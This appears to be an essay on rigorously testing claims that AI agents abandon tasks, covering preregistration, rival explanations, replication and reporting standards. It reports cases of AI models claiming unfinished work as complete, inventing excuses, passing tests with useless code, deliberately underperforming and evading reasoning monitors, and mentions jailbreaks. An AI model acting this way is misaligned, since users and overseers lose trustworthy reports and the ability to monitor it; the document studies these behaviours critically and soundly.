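Stopping when the result looks good causes a similar error, which is harder to notice because the tester may perform only one kind of test. Suppose someone plans up to 500 runs, checks the p-value after every 100, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. If the factor has no effect, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, not 5%. With ten checks, it is about 19%. The final report may look normal because it gives one comparison, one sample size and one p-value.

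The tester can fix the number of runs in advance and analyse the results only at the end. If runs are expensive, the tester can reasonably plan a few checks with a stricter threshold. For five equally spaced checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. Stopping early because nothing has appeared is also a mistake, since a small sample will usually give a non-significant result even when the effect is real.

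### Registering the analysis

A reader can't tell from a finished report which outcomes the tester tried or how often they looked at the results. The reader can check this if the tester registers the plan before the first run, in a public place that records the date. If the developer's test of the sentence about compaction were extended to more tasks, the analysis part of the plan could be quite short.

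| Decision | What the developer registers |
|---|---|
| Population | Repair tasks from the company's own closed tickets, with 40 drawn at random |
| Runs | Five per task in each arm, 400 in total |
| Main outcome | Share of runs labelled "abandoned" |
| Main test | Average of the 40 differences between arms, with a 95% interval |
| Checks before the end | None |
| Undetermined runs | Left out of the main result, then counted first all as abandoned and then all as not |
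| Result that would count against the claim | An interval that excludes a drop of ten points or more |

The last row is included so that the developer doesn't treat every result as support. If the interval runs from a drop of four points to a rise of three, the developer can conclude that the sentence doesn't have a large enough effect to justify adding it. If it runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of two, the test is inconclusive and the developer needs more tasks.

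The row on undetermined runs matters because tests of agents produce enough broken runs to move the result by several points. If a problem arises that couldn't have been foreseen, such as a harness update halfway through, the developer can change the plan, as long as they report what changed and when, and give the result under the original plan if it can still be calculated.

Registration doesn't improve a bad measure. Lynch's comparison of lengths would have been just as poor a measure if he had registered it in full detail. Researchers can still explore their data after registering. Someone who finds an unexpected pattern, as in the type-error experiment, should report it as exploratory, then register it as the main outcome of a new experiment on different tasks.

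## Testing claims about why a model stopped

Suppose the developer's logs show that the model abandoned the 50-error task in six of ten runs, and that nothing outside the model ended any of them. The model might have been lazy, as a frustrated user would probably say, or it might have misjudged the work or mistaken a passing test for the end of the job. Each explanation fits the same count. To tell them apart, the tester has to find a change to the task that would alter the stopping rate if one explanation were right but make little difference if the others were.

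### Six explanations and their predictions

The table gives one such change for each of six explanations. In the first five rows, the tester compares two arms that involve the same work, and the prompt always asks for all 50 fixes.

| Explanation | What the tester varies | Result that favours this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of stopping at the first sign of success | After 20 fixes, the checker prints "20 files passed, 30 errors left" or only "30 errors left" | More stops after "passed", even though the prompt states that the final check covers all 50 |
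| Training against endless loops | The checker reports the same facts in identical or in varied wording | More stops when the wording repeats |
| Catering to an imagined grader | The prompt states that a later check will cover 20 of the errors or all 50 | The model stops near whatever number the check covers |
| Wrong estimate of the work | The harness supplies an accurate estimate of the remaining work or an irrelevant number | Fewer stops, but only where the model's own estimate was too high |
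| Safety rule applied too widely | The same code has alarming names ("exploit") or dull ones ("invoice") | More stops with alarming names, unless the prompt explains that the work is authorised |
| Stable preference against the task | Before starting, the model chooses between this task and another of equal length and difficulty | It avoids this task however the tester words or orders the options |

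Some of these explanations concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the behavior that a grader scores highly. If high-scoring attempts usually ended just after a test passed, the model could have learned to treat a passing test as a cue to stop. Developers also have good reason to train agents not to keep repeating a failed step for hours. A model trained this way might mistake any repetitive job for that kind of loop, including fixing 50 similar errors when every fix works.

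Outsiders can't inspect a model's training, so they can test only what triggers a stop in the trained model. More than one explanation may be true. For example, a length penalty, which lowers the score of longer runs during training, could cause a preference against long tasks.

Published results rarely separate the six explanations. *When May an Agent Stop?* reports that requiring evidence of completion eliminated premature stops. It reports the same result for three kinds of fault that were new to the agents, with no premature stops in 18 runs under the new method and six in 18 under the ordinary controller. These results would be expected if agents had been accepting the first sign of success, but a rule against unsupported claims of completion should reduce early stops whatever causes them.

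More direct evidence shows that models misjudge whether they can finish. *BAGEN* (2026) asked agents at each turn whether the task was still feasible, and tested ending the run when the answer was no. This policy saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the runs it ended would have succeeded. A model that acted on such estimates would abandon some work it could have done. However, *BAGEN* also found that agents were persistently optimistic and recognized failure late, which would make a model carry on for too long.

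*SkillHorizon* reports a trend that fits several explanations. Among failed runs that the agent ended with a final answer, the share in which it had done little and left most of its tool allowance unused rose from 2.4% at the smallest workload to 54.0% at the largest. Overestimating the work, disliking long tasks or running out of ideas would each produce this trend.

The breakdown by type of work is more useful. At the largest workload, GPT-5.6 Sol met 34.1% of its goals overall but 85.8% in the finance tasks. A simple tendency to quit long jobs should have hurt the finance tasks too. (Goal completion is only an indirect measure of stopping, so this is a reason to doubt that explanation and not a refutation of it.)

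### What two practitioners suspect

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large, loosely specified projects over a period of months. Opus 4.5 often skipped parts of the work and claimed to have finished. It tended to skip harder parts whose completion was difficult to check. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the model would call it future work or cite time constraints that didn't exist.

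Greenblatt guesses that reinforcement learning rewarded models for skipping parts where a failure would have been obvious, and for finishing early because of a length penalty or the risk of running out of context. He speculates that the models seek apparent success. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its 200,000-token context window was full, while Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. This is some evidence that models don't quit at a fixed length, but the two models also differ in ways other than their context windows.

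Fu more specifically suspects that agents do just enough to satisfy the grader they expect. Fu bases this on runs in which the agent reasoned about which tests an evaluation would probably include, and distinguishes it from reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes. Fu's clearest example comes from research at DeepMind. An agent writes a correct test that checks only that an empty list produces an empty list, then passes it with a useless program that always returns an empty list.

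The example fits both the imagined-grader explanation and a habit of stopping at the first passing test equally well. Fu also cites an OpenAI training run in which the model wrote that it might be under evaluation in 2% of cases on alignment tests at first and 20.6% later, while the rate on capability tests stayed at zero. A list of type errors is much more like a capability test than an alignment test, which weakens the case for an imagined grader in ordinary coding work. However, a likely grader may influence a model even if the model doesn't write about one.

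Neither account is a controlled test. Greenblatt acknowledges that he uses the models in an unusual way, which probably makes the problem more common, and that it is often unclear whether he is seeing misalignment or a lack of capability. Fu gives no counts for the original observation. They also differ on the trend. Fu finds that the problem tends to worsen as models become more capable, while Greenblatt found Opus 4.6 significantly better than 4.5. Their posts are good sources of hypotheses, and it would be sensible to start with the table's tests of early success and of the grader.

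### Offering models a way out

Preference is the hardest of the six explanations to test, because a model can stop without preferring anything else. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) approached the problem by giving models an explicit exit and counting how often the models used it, or "bailed".

The researchers gave the model a way to leave the conversation: a tool it could call, a phrase it could write, or a message inserted after its reply asking whether it wanted to leave. In each case, they told the model that leaving meant switching to a new conversation and that its answer would not affect the current conversation. They had three open-weight models continue real conversations that users had held with other chatbots. They also wrote 1,630 test prompts, called BailBench, and sampled many models ten times on each prompt.

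| Setting | Share with a bail |
|---|---|
| Real conversations, before correction | 0.28–32% |
| Real conversations, after correction | 0.06–7% |
| BailBench, median OpenAI model | 1.7% |
| BailBench, median Anthropic model | 2.2% |
| BailBench, median open-weight model | 3.9% |

The corrections allow for two problems. Models bailed more often when the earlier replies came from a different model, for reasons Ensign and colleagues could not explain, and this may have inflated the rates up to fourfold. The inserted message also caused false alarms. In 1,852 of the 8,319 bails by one Qwen model (22%), the model had misunderstood the message, for example by treating it as more text to rephrase or translate. The corrected range is rough because it appears to apply the largest inflation to every rate and one model's false-alarm rate to the others.

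The order of the options could matter more than either problem. Ensign and colleagues gave a small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, 59 prompts that offered no obvious reason to leave. It left 59% of the time when the message mentioned leaving first and 11% when the message mentioned continuing first. This model was an extreme case, but for some others the direction of the bias changed with the wording or the set of prompts.

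The method of exit also changed which prompts led models to leave. Rewording an exit mostly changed how often models left rather than which kinds of prompt led them to leave, so the behaviour wasn't random. But a stable preference should appear whichever exit the model has, and this one often didn't. Ensign and colleagues don't dismiss the preferences for this reason, because people's preferences also shift with the wording of a question. That is a fair point about whether such preferences would matter, but testers can't use it to distinguish a preference that appears with only one exit from an effect of that exit.

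The study also bears on the safety-rule explanation. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, tended to reduce refusals but increase bailing. In two Qwen models, the estimated rate of bailing without refusing reached 34%, compared with 0–2% normally. If one safety rule produced both behaviours, a jailbreak should have reduced both. But jailbreaks can themselves make models bail, so the added text may have caused the increase.

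Ensign and colleagues conclude that many models will use an exit if they have one, and that bailing and refusing appear to be distinct. They list as an open question whether any underlying "desire to leave the conversation" exists.

One of their side experiments supports that caution. To test whether the mere presence of a tool mattered, they gave Qwen one that only produced a random word, and the model used it to avoid answering awkward requests. A model might likewise call an exit tool to decline a request, not because it prefers another conversation.

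The rates don't carry over to abandoned work because BailBench consists of single messages, 1,460 of them harm-related requests, and the model has permission to exit. The method could still be adapted to the 50-error task. The developer could offer the model a switch to another repair job of the same size, vary the order and wording of the offer, and see whether the model leaves the type errors more often than it leaves the other job.

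### The lesson from ape language

In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams of researchers believed they had taught sign language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had the same hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he documented every session and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, repeats these mistakes. They object to the field's reliance on anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and falsely denied being a robot. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

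A related complaint is that experiments lack controls. In one experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers took this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but it also fits the more mundane hypothesis that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues add that the field lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that alarming scenarios can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. For example, a model given conflicting instructions about shutting down may waver between them, and this can seem threatening even though the same wavering between two desserts would not.

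Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which attribute beliefs and desires to a model. Deception, for example, requires a model to mislead someone while internally representing the facts accurately, and researchers should show both before using the word.

Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that weaker evidence is acceptable when the possible consequences are grave. They compare the situation to a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. One bad call might be cheating or a mistake, and only the pattern over many calls can show which. They agree that anecdotes are useful for highlighting risks and that quick, rough reports are sometimes justified when models change every few months. One paper they discuss presents its single example as an existence proof, without claiming anything about frequency.

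If an agent reports a security repair as complete but has left half of it undone, that single case is a good reason to spend a day investigating, even if it never happens again, but a poor reason to announce that the model deceives its users.

### "Lazy" and "unwilling"

People who call a worker lazy usually mean that the worker could do more and is avoiding effort. Resuming stopped runs can test whether the model could do more, but testing whether it is avoiding effort needs a separate experiment. The developer could write a script that safely makes the remaining 30 fixes, and tell the model about it after the twentieth fix. In one arm the model can run the script with a single command, and in the other it has to make the edits itself. If it stops equally often in both arms, avoiding effort is a poor explanation.

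"Unwilling" makes a stronger claim, that the model is averse to this task in particular. The choice between two equal jobs tests that claim. A verbal refusal is not enough, since a safety rule or a misreading could produce the same words. Even careful observers sometimes use such language. Greenblatt writes that the models sometimes seem "desperate to exit", but adds that he means the structure of the behaviour and that the emotional tone of their output doesn't seem desperate.

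A label like Anthropic's "laziness" is harmless if the researcher defines it as a set of behaviours and readers keep the definition in mind. Headlines usually omit the definition, though, and a direct description of the behaviour, such as "stopped with work undone in six of ten runs", is as short as most explanations of "lazy".

### The reasons a model gives

A model's own explanation is a poor guide to why it stopped. In the Cursor refusal, for example, the model gave a reason that didn't mention the instruction it was probably following. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that training makes this worse, because it rewards models for giving reasons that human evaluators find acceptable. Evaluators can find "I've left the rest for future work" acceptable even if it had nothing to do with why the model stopped.

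An investigator can test a stated reason by removing it and seeing whether the model still stops. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses experiments of this type to evaluate explanations of what models do. The developer's added sentence about compaction tests the model's claim about its context limit in the same way. If the model stopped just as often with that sentence but now called each stop "a natural checkpoint", the original reason was probably an after-the-fact excuse.

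Greenblatt also reports that when he asks "did you complete the full instructions?", the model immediately admits that it didn't. He takes this as a sign that the model might have known at some level that the work was unfinished, though he is unsure. The question may prompt the answer, much as Nim's trainers prompted his signs. To control for this, an evaluator can ask the same question after runs that were complete. If the model answers "no" after 90% of unfinished runs and 10% of finished ones, its admission is strong evidence that work remains, but the admission is nearly worthless as evidence if the second figure is 80%. Even in the first case, the model may not have noticed the unfinished work until it was asked.

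### Visible reasoning

The reasoning text in a transcript, often called a chain of thought, is suggestive evidence of what drives a model, according to Summerfield and colleagues, but they warn against reading it literally. Researchers call the text faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the written steps affect the conclusion and disclose everything critical to it. Text can meet one requirement and fail the other, as when a model uses its written reasoning about the remaining errors but never mentions the token count that tipped the decision.

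Models often leave out of their written reasoning something that influenced their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints about the right answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Summerfield and colleagues put the share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning at 20–30%, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts it below 20% for models trained by reinforcement learning.

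If a factor that causes a model to stop appeared in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, not finding it there would be weak evidence against it. A tester who thought a suspected cause was 50% likely should lower that only to about 43% after reading a chain of thought that doesn't mention it. Stopping a task may differ from answering test questions, so these numbers are only an illustration.

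How far the text can be trusted also varies. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* finds that how much the reasoning matters to the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that reasoning that was reliable on ten errors will be reliable on 258.

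To find out whether the reasoning affects the decision to stop, a tester can restart a run just before it ends and change the text. The test needs a control for format, because *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can either act or abstain, found that merely disrupting the format of the reasoning changed what they did. A tester who deleted the reasoning and saw a different decision would therefore overestimate the importance of its content. When *Why2Speak* compared partial reasoning with neutral filler, the content still had a modest effect. For the 50-error task, the developer could replace "I'm running out of context" with a neutral sentence of the same length in one set of runs and leave it unchanged in another.

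The reasoning of newer models may reveal less. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety card as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well it can be monitored. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

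These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning. The findings make an innocent-looking chain of thought weaker evidence that Astra was trying its best, but they don't show that Astra quits early and conceals why. OpenAI calls for methods that go beyond reading the reasoning.

One such method uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, on these activations. The probes could predict from the first round of a task whether the agent would fail, much earlier than methods that use only its behaviour. A probe could make this prediction by detecting that the task is hard, so the result does not show that the model knew it would fail.

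A probe for abandonment would have to distinguish runs the model later abandoned from runs of the same task in which it kept trying and failed. Even then, researchers would need to alter the activity the probe detects and show that the stopping rate changes. Only someone with access to the model's internals can do this, so most users who want to know why a hosted model stopped must rely on changing the task.

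## Replicating and reporting a result

A finding about how often or why a model stops early is more credible if a second attempt, preferably by someone else, gives the same result. People use "replication" for several different exercises, which support different claims.

### Three kinds of replication

| Kind | What changes | Mistakes it can expose | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Only the random draws and the date, with the same code, tasks and model | A result due to luck or to one odd day on the server | A rate or a cause, for that exact setup |
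| Independent repeat | The team and its code, which it writes from the published description | Programming errors, or a coding rule that only its authors can apply | The same rate or cause, with less reliance on one team |
| New test | The tasks, the model or the harness | A result peculiar to one task, model or harness | A rate or cause beyond the original setup, or a motive if rival explanations predict different results |

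If a complete log shows that a model abandoned a task in one run, that finding holds even if the model finishes the task in ten later runs. Rerunning the task can only show whether the model abandons it again.

Rerunning the 50-error task gives a more precise estimate of how often a model abandons that task, but not of how often it abandons similar tasks. In AI 800-3 (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for accuracy. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on the larger population of similar questions.

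Rerunning an experiment can leave a flaw in its design intact, even when an independent team does it. A team that faithfully repeated the August 2026 type-error experiment would probably see the same early quitting, but still couldn't tell whether the model was reacting to the number of errors or the amount of work. To find out, it would need new tasks in which the two vary separately.

Repeating an experiment adds even less support to a claim about why the model stopped early. If a preference against long tasks and a wrong estimate of the work would both cause early stops, both would cause them again in the rerun, so the result wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations.

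Testers sometimes call a replication a failure because only one of the two studies found a significant effect. It is better to compare the sizes of the effects. Suppose the developer's sentence about compaction cut early stops from six in ten runs to one in ten, and a colleague's rerun with 100 runs per arm finds 45 and 20. The first study put the reduction at 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 75. The rerun puts it at 25, with an interval of roughly 12 to 37. These results are compatible. The rerun supports the claim that the sentence helps, but suggests that the first estimate was too high. (The smaller rerun of the winter break test had an interval too wide to settle anything.)

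### Identical requests, different answers

Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token instead of sampling. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

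The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the total. For example, starting from 10²⁰, adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

The same prompt can produce different text depending on how busy the server is. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. This slightly shifts the model's probabilities for the next token. When two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. A common explanation for the variation is that the many cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this isn't the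 main cause, because multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result each time.

If two runs of an agent differ by one word early on, the agent might open a different file in each, after which the runs have little in common. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the output can change with the number and version of the graphics chips, as well as with the batch size. The variation is especially large in reasoning models, because a small rounding difference in the first tokens can lead to a different chain of thought.

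Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts then matched. But the server became slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the faster version of the new routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running open-weight models, builds on this work.

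Exact repetition helps with finding bugs but not with estimating a rate. At temperature zero on such a server, 100 runs of one prompt are the same run 100 times, provided the tools also return the same output. A tester who wants both repeatable runs and a rate can sample normally, then set and record a different random seed, the number that determines the draws, for each run. Users of a hosted model don't control its servers, so they can't expect any single run to recur and have to compare rates over many runs.

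### Four words that changed a result

Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, set out to update an earlier study of whether models understand indirect answers. For example, if someone replies to a dinner invitation with "I have an exam tomorrow", the model should conclude that the answer is no. Three of the earlier study's six prompts began "Finish the following text:". Some models finished the text without writing yes or no, so Korde and Resnik changed the opening to "Finish the following text with yes or no:".

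Cohere had withdrawn its model used in the original study, so Korde and Resnik tested its Command R+ instead, and accuracy rose from 60.2% to 79.8%. They considered crediting the increase to a better model, but then ran Command R+ with the original prompts. For the three prompts they had changed, accuracy fell from about 79% with their versions to about 1% with the originals. With the originals, the model had hardly ever given an answer that the scoring program could identify, so the low scores reflected the format of its replies rather than its understanding.

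The same thing could easily happen in a study of abandonment. Suppose someone repeats the 50-error test with a new model and adds "until all errors are fixed" to the prompt. If early stops become rarer, readers will probably credit the model, even if the added wording caused the change. It is safer to run the original materials unchanged first, then make each change separately and measure its effect.

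OpenAI's models also scored higher than in the earlier study. Korde and Resnik suggest that OpenAI had improved them, which is plausible, but Korde and Resnik had also changed three prompts and the way the program extracted answers, and they didn't rerun these models with the old materials. They note that it is hard to identify the source of an improvement in a closed model.

A study that reuses another study's materials also repeats any mistakes in them. In the data for the earlier study, a parent who is asked about finding a new school replies "We're still shopping around", and the answer is recorded as yes. Korde and Resnik disagree, as most readers probably would. A model that answers no is marked wrong in every study that uses that item, so two studies can agree closely because they share an error.

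### Keeping a test repeatable

Hosted products change without notice, and even a developer may fail to reproduce its users' complaints, as Anthropic did at first. A task's environment can also change. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that website changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer. The grading program looked for parts of pages that no longer existed, which lowered one agent's measured score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. A tester relying on such a program could record finished work as unfinished.

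With a hosted model, the tester should at least use a dated snapshot. This fixes the model but not the servers it runs on, and the developer can still retire the snapshot. With an open-weight model, the tester can avoid these problems by keeping the files and recording the serving software and any compression applied to the model. But a result for an open-weight model may not hold for the hosted product that people are complaining about.

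Replication requires keeping the harness at one version, with automatic updates turned off. A complete image of the working environment, including the project files and the type checker, preserves most of the remaining software. Stored copies of websites work better than live ones.

Stored transcripts are still useful after a developer withdraws a model, because researchers can apply a better coding rule to the old runs. They can no longer run new experiments on that model, and testing its successor answers a different question.

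### What a report should include

| Item | Reason to report it |
|---|---|
| Model and snapshot | One product name can cover several versions |
| Dates of the runs | Readers can compare them with later news of bugs and updates |
| Harness and version | The harness decides when a run ends and may add text of its own |
| Full prompts, including the system prompt | A few words can change the result completely |
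| Settings, such as effort and temperature | Defaults vary between products and change over time |
| Limits on steps, time, tokens and cost | A run that hit a limit was not abandoned |
| Tasks, with starting files and proof that each can be finished | An impossible task makes a justified stop look like abandonment |
| Number of runs per task and per arm | Many runs of one task support only a claim about that task |
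| Exclusions and the reasons for them | Leaving out broken runs changes the denominator |
| Coding rule and the date it was frozen | Others can label the same logs, and can see that the rule came before the results |
| Judge accuracy, for abandoned and other runs separately | A few false alarms can double a low rate |
| All outcomes measured | With 20 outcomes, one will often look significant by luck |
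| Intervals | They show which rates and differences are still plausible |
| Transcripts | Readers can check the labels and look for other causes |
| Null results | If only positive results appear, effects seem larger and more common than they are |

A good harness records the first six items automatically, so reporting them takes a few minutes. Transcripts are harder to publish because they may contain private code or passwords. If the tester can't publish all of them, a random sample with the secrets removed is more informative than a few striking examples. The tester could also let an outside reader inspect the full set and publish what they find.

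### What existing guidance covers

In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices for choosing what to measure, running automated benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. According to DCOD's French summary, *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), the draft stresses documenting settings such as reasoning effort and temperature, and gives fixed budgets for agents, for example 500,000 weighted tokens. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds that the draft covers results for individual test items, suitably qualified claims and, as an emerging practice, the release of transcripts.

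The comment mainly criticizes how the draft handles repeated runs. The draft treats the number of attempts at each item mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, want repetition to be a basic requirement. Their reasoning applies to abandonment too. Suppose two models each abandon 20% of their runs on a set of 20 tasks. One abandons the same four tasks every time, and the other abandons every task about one time in five. Users of the first model can avoid those four tasks or find out what is special about them, but users of the second can't predict which run will fail. With one run per task, both models would get about the same score.

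The draft also focuses on what models can do. A capability score may not distinguish a model that tried and failed from one that quit, so a tester could follow the draft closely and still have no rule for coding abandonment.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, which builds on the NIST draft. Under this guidance, evaluators should check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. If they refine the protocol as they go, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Both are good rules for a study of abandonment, but the guidance excludes three things that most such studies involve: tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation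 of results.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, is closer to what such a study needs because it deals with agents. It covers whether only an agent with the relevant ability can solve a task, whether a passing score means success, and how to report the results. Its 13 reporting items include open data and code, evidence of how much known flaws affect the scores, statistical significance and comparison with baselines. Other items require a frozen environment and evidence that a model judge is accurate, is consistent and agrees with people. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks, none satisfied every reporting item.

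A benchmark can reward agents for abandoning tasks. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The scoring program counts these as passed if the agent leaves the records unchanged. An agent that returns nothing therefore scores 38%, slightly more than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scores 35%. Requiring the agent to explain why the request is impossible would fix this.

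The checklist's reporting items are mainly for people who build benchmarks, and they omit the model snapshot, the dates of the runs and any excluded runs. A tester who follows the checklist needs to add these, along with a rule for deciding why each run ended.

In some of the most relevant recent work, researchers at Princeton University used a model to audit complete agent logs against rules fixed in advance, such as charging the correct amount. The auditor had to quote the passage that showed a violation and rate how serious it was. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores alone would not have revealed. The comment gives no error rate for the auditor, and the rules cover only what an agent must not do, so the audit would miss work left undone. The method would be easy to adapt, though. An auditor could quote the last sign of remaining work and the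 first sign that the model had decided to stop, and a person could check both passages in seconds.

### The type-error experiment against the list

The marks below are for the write-up of the August 2026 experiment, which also links to a repository.

| Item | Mark | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Model and snapshot | Partly met | Names Qwen-3-Coder-30B, but not the exact files or serving software |
| Dates | Missing | No dates for the runs |
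| Harness | Partly met | Mentions a shell, but no name or version |
| Full prompts | Partly met | Prints the task and grading text, but no system prompt |
| Settings | Missing | No temperature or other sampling settings |
| Limits | Partly met | 100 steps, with no token or time limit stated |
| Tasks | Partly met | Explains the environment and how the error counts were varied, but a full repair of 258 errors would not fit within the step limit |
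| Number of runs | Met | 100 in each condition |
| Exclusions | Partly met | Five runs have no stated ending |
| Coding rule | Partly met | Grades from files and commits, but doesn't define a verified repair |
| Judge accuracy | Missing | No check of the grading against a human reading |
| All outcomes | Partly met | Doesn't say how many runs quit in the two grading arms |
| Intervals | Missing | Gives only the smallest detectable change, about 19 points |
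| Transcripts | Partly met | Excerpts from four of 500 runs |
| Null results | Met | Reports that cheating did not detectably increase |

Some of these gaps matter much less than others. Readers can calculate the intervals from the counts. Missing dates would be a serious problem with a hosted product, but a downloaded open-weight model doesn't change. Five runs have no stated ending, two of the runs with ten errors and three of those with 51. They probably reached the step limit, as two runs with 258 errors did, and they are too few to alter the main result.

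The lack of a definition of "repair" and the unchecked grading matter more, because together they leave the 41 partial-credit repairs uncertain. The rise in quitting without an edit depends less on judgement, since a script can easily detect whether the model changed any code.

### Minimum evidence for each claim

The thresholds in this table are a proposal and don't come from any existing standard.

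| Claim | Minimum evidence | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The model abandoned a task | One complete log that someone else can authenticate, with work left that the model could have done, no external stop and no good reason to stop | A screenshot of the last message |
| It does so at some rate | At least 100 runs, a coding rule frozen beforehand, measured errors for whoever labels the runs, and an interval. A claim about a type of task needs at least 40 tasks of that type | A number of complaints |
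| A factor causes it | A comparison that changes only that factor, in shuffled order, with one main outcome named in advance and an interval that excludes zero. A rerun on another day should agree | A change that coincided with an update |
| It has a particular motive | The evidence for a cause, plus tests in which the motive and its main rivals predict different results, on at least three kinds of task | The model's own explanation |

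The numbers are round, and 100 runs is not a special threshold. With ten abandonments in 100 runs, the interval is about 6% to 17%, which is narrow enough to tell a common problem from a rare one. Estimating the rate more precisely takes more runs. Far fewer would be enough to show a very large effect, such as the one in the type-error experiment, where the number of runs that quit without a repair edit rose from 1 to 71.

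Requiring evidence from three kinds of task before attributing a motive to a model is meant to rule out habits tied to one type of work. If a model avoids long lists of type errors but works through equally long lists of broken links and missing translations, it probably doesn't have a general preference against long tasks.

One objection to strict standards is that they delay warnings. If an agent reports a half-finished security repair as complete, planning a study, collecting 40 tasks and finding someone to repeat the study could take weeks, and other users might release unsafe software in the meantime. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the study is ready.

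People can publish at any stage if they claim only what the table allows. The person who found the half-finished repair can send the log to the developer and post it the same day, labelled "one run, log attached, not yet repeated, frequency unknown". This report meets the standard in the table's first row and gives other users enough information to check their own repairs. If five of them find the same problem, the warning becomes more urgent, but the frequency is still unknown.

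Labels tend to get dropped when people retell a story, so the title should contain the limited claim too. One run is enough to support the title "An agent reported a half-finished security repair as complete," but "This model lies about its work" would need the evidence in the last row.
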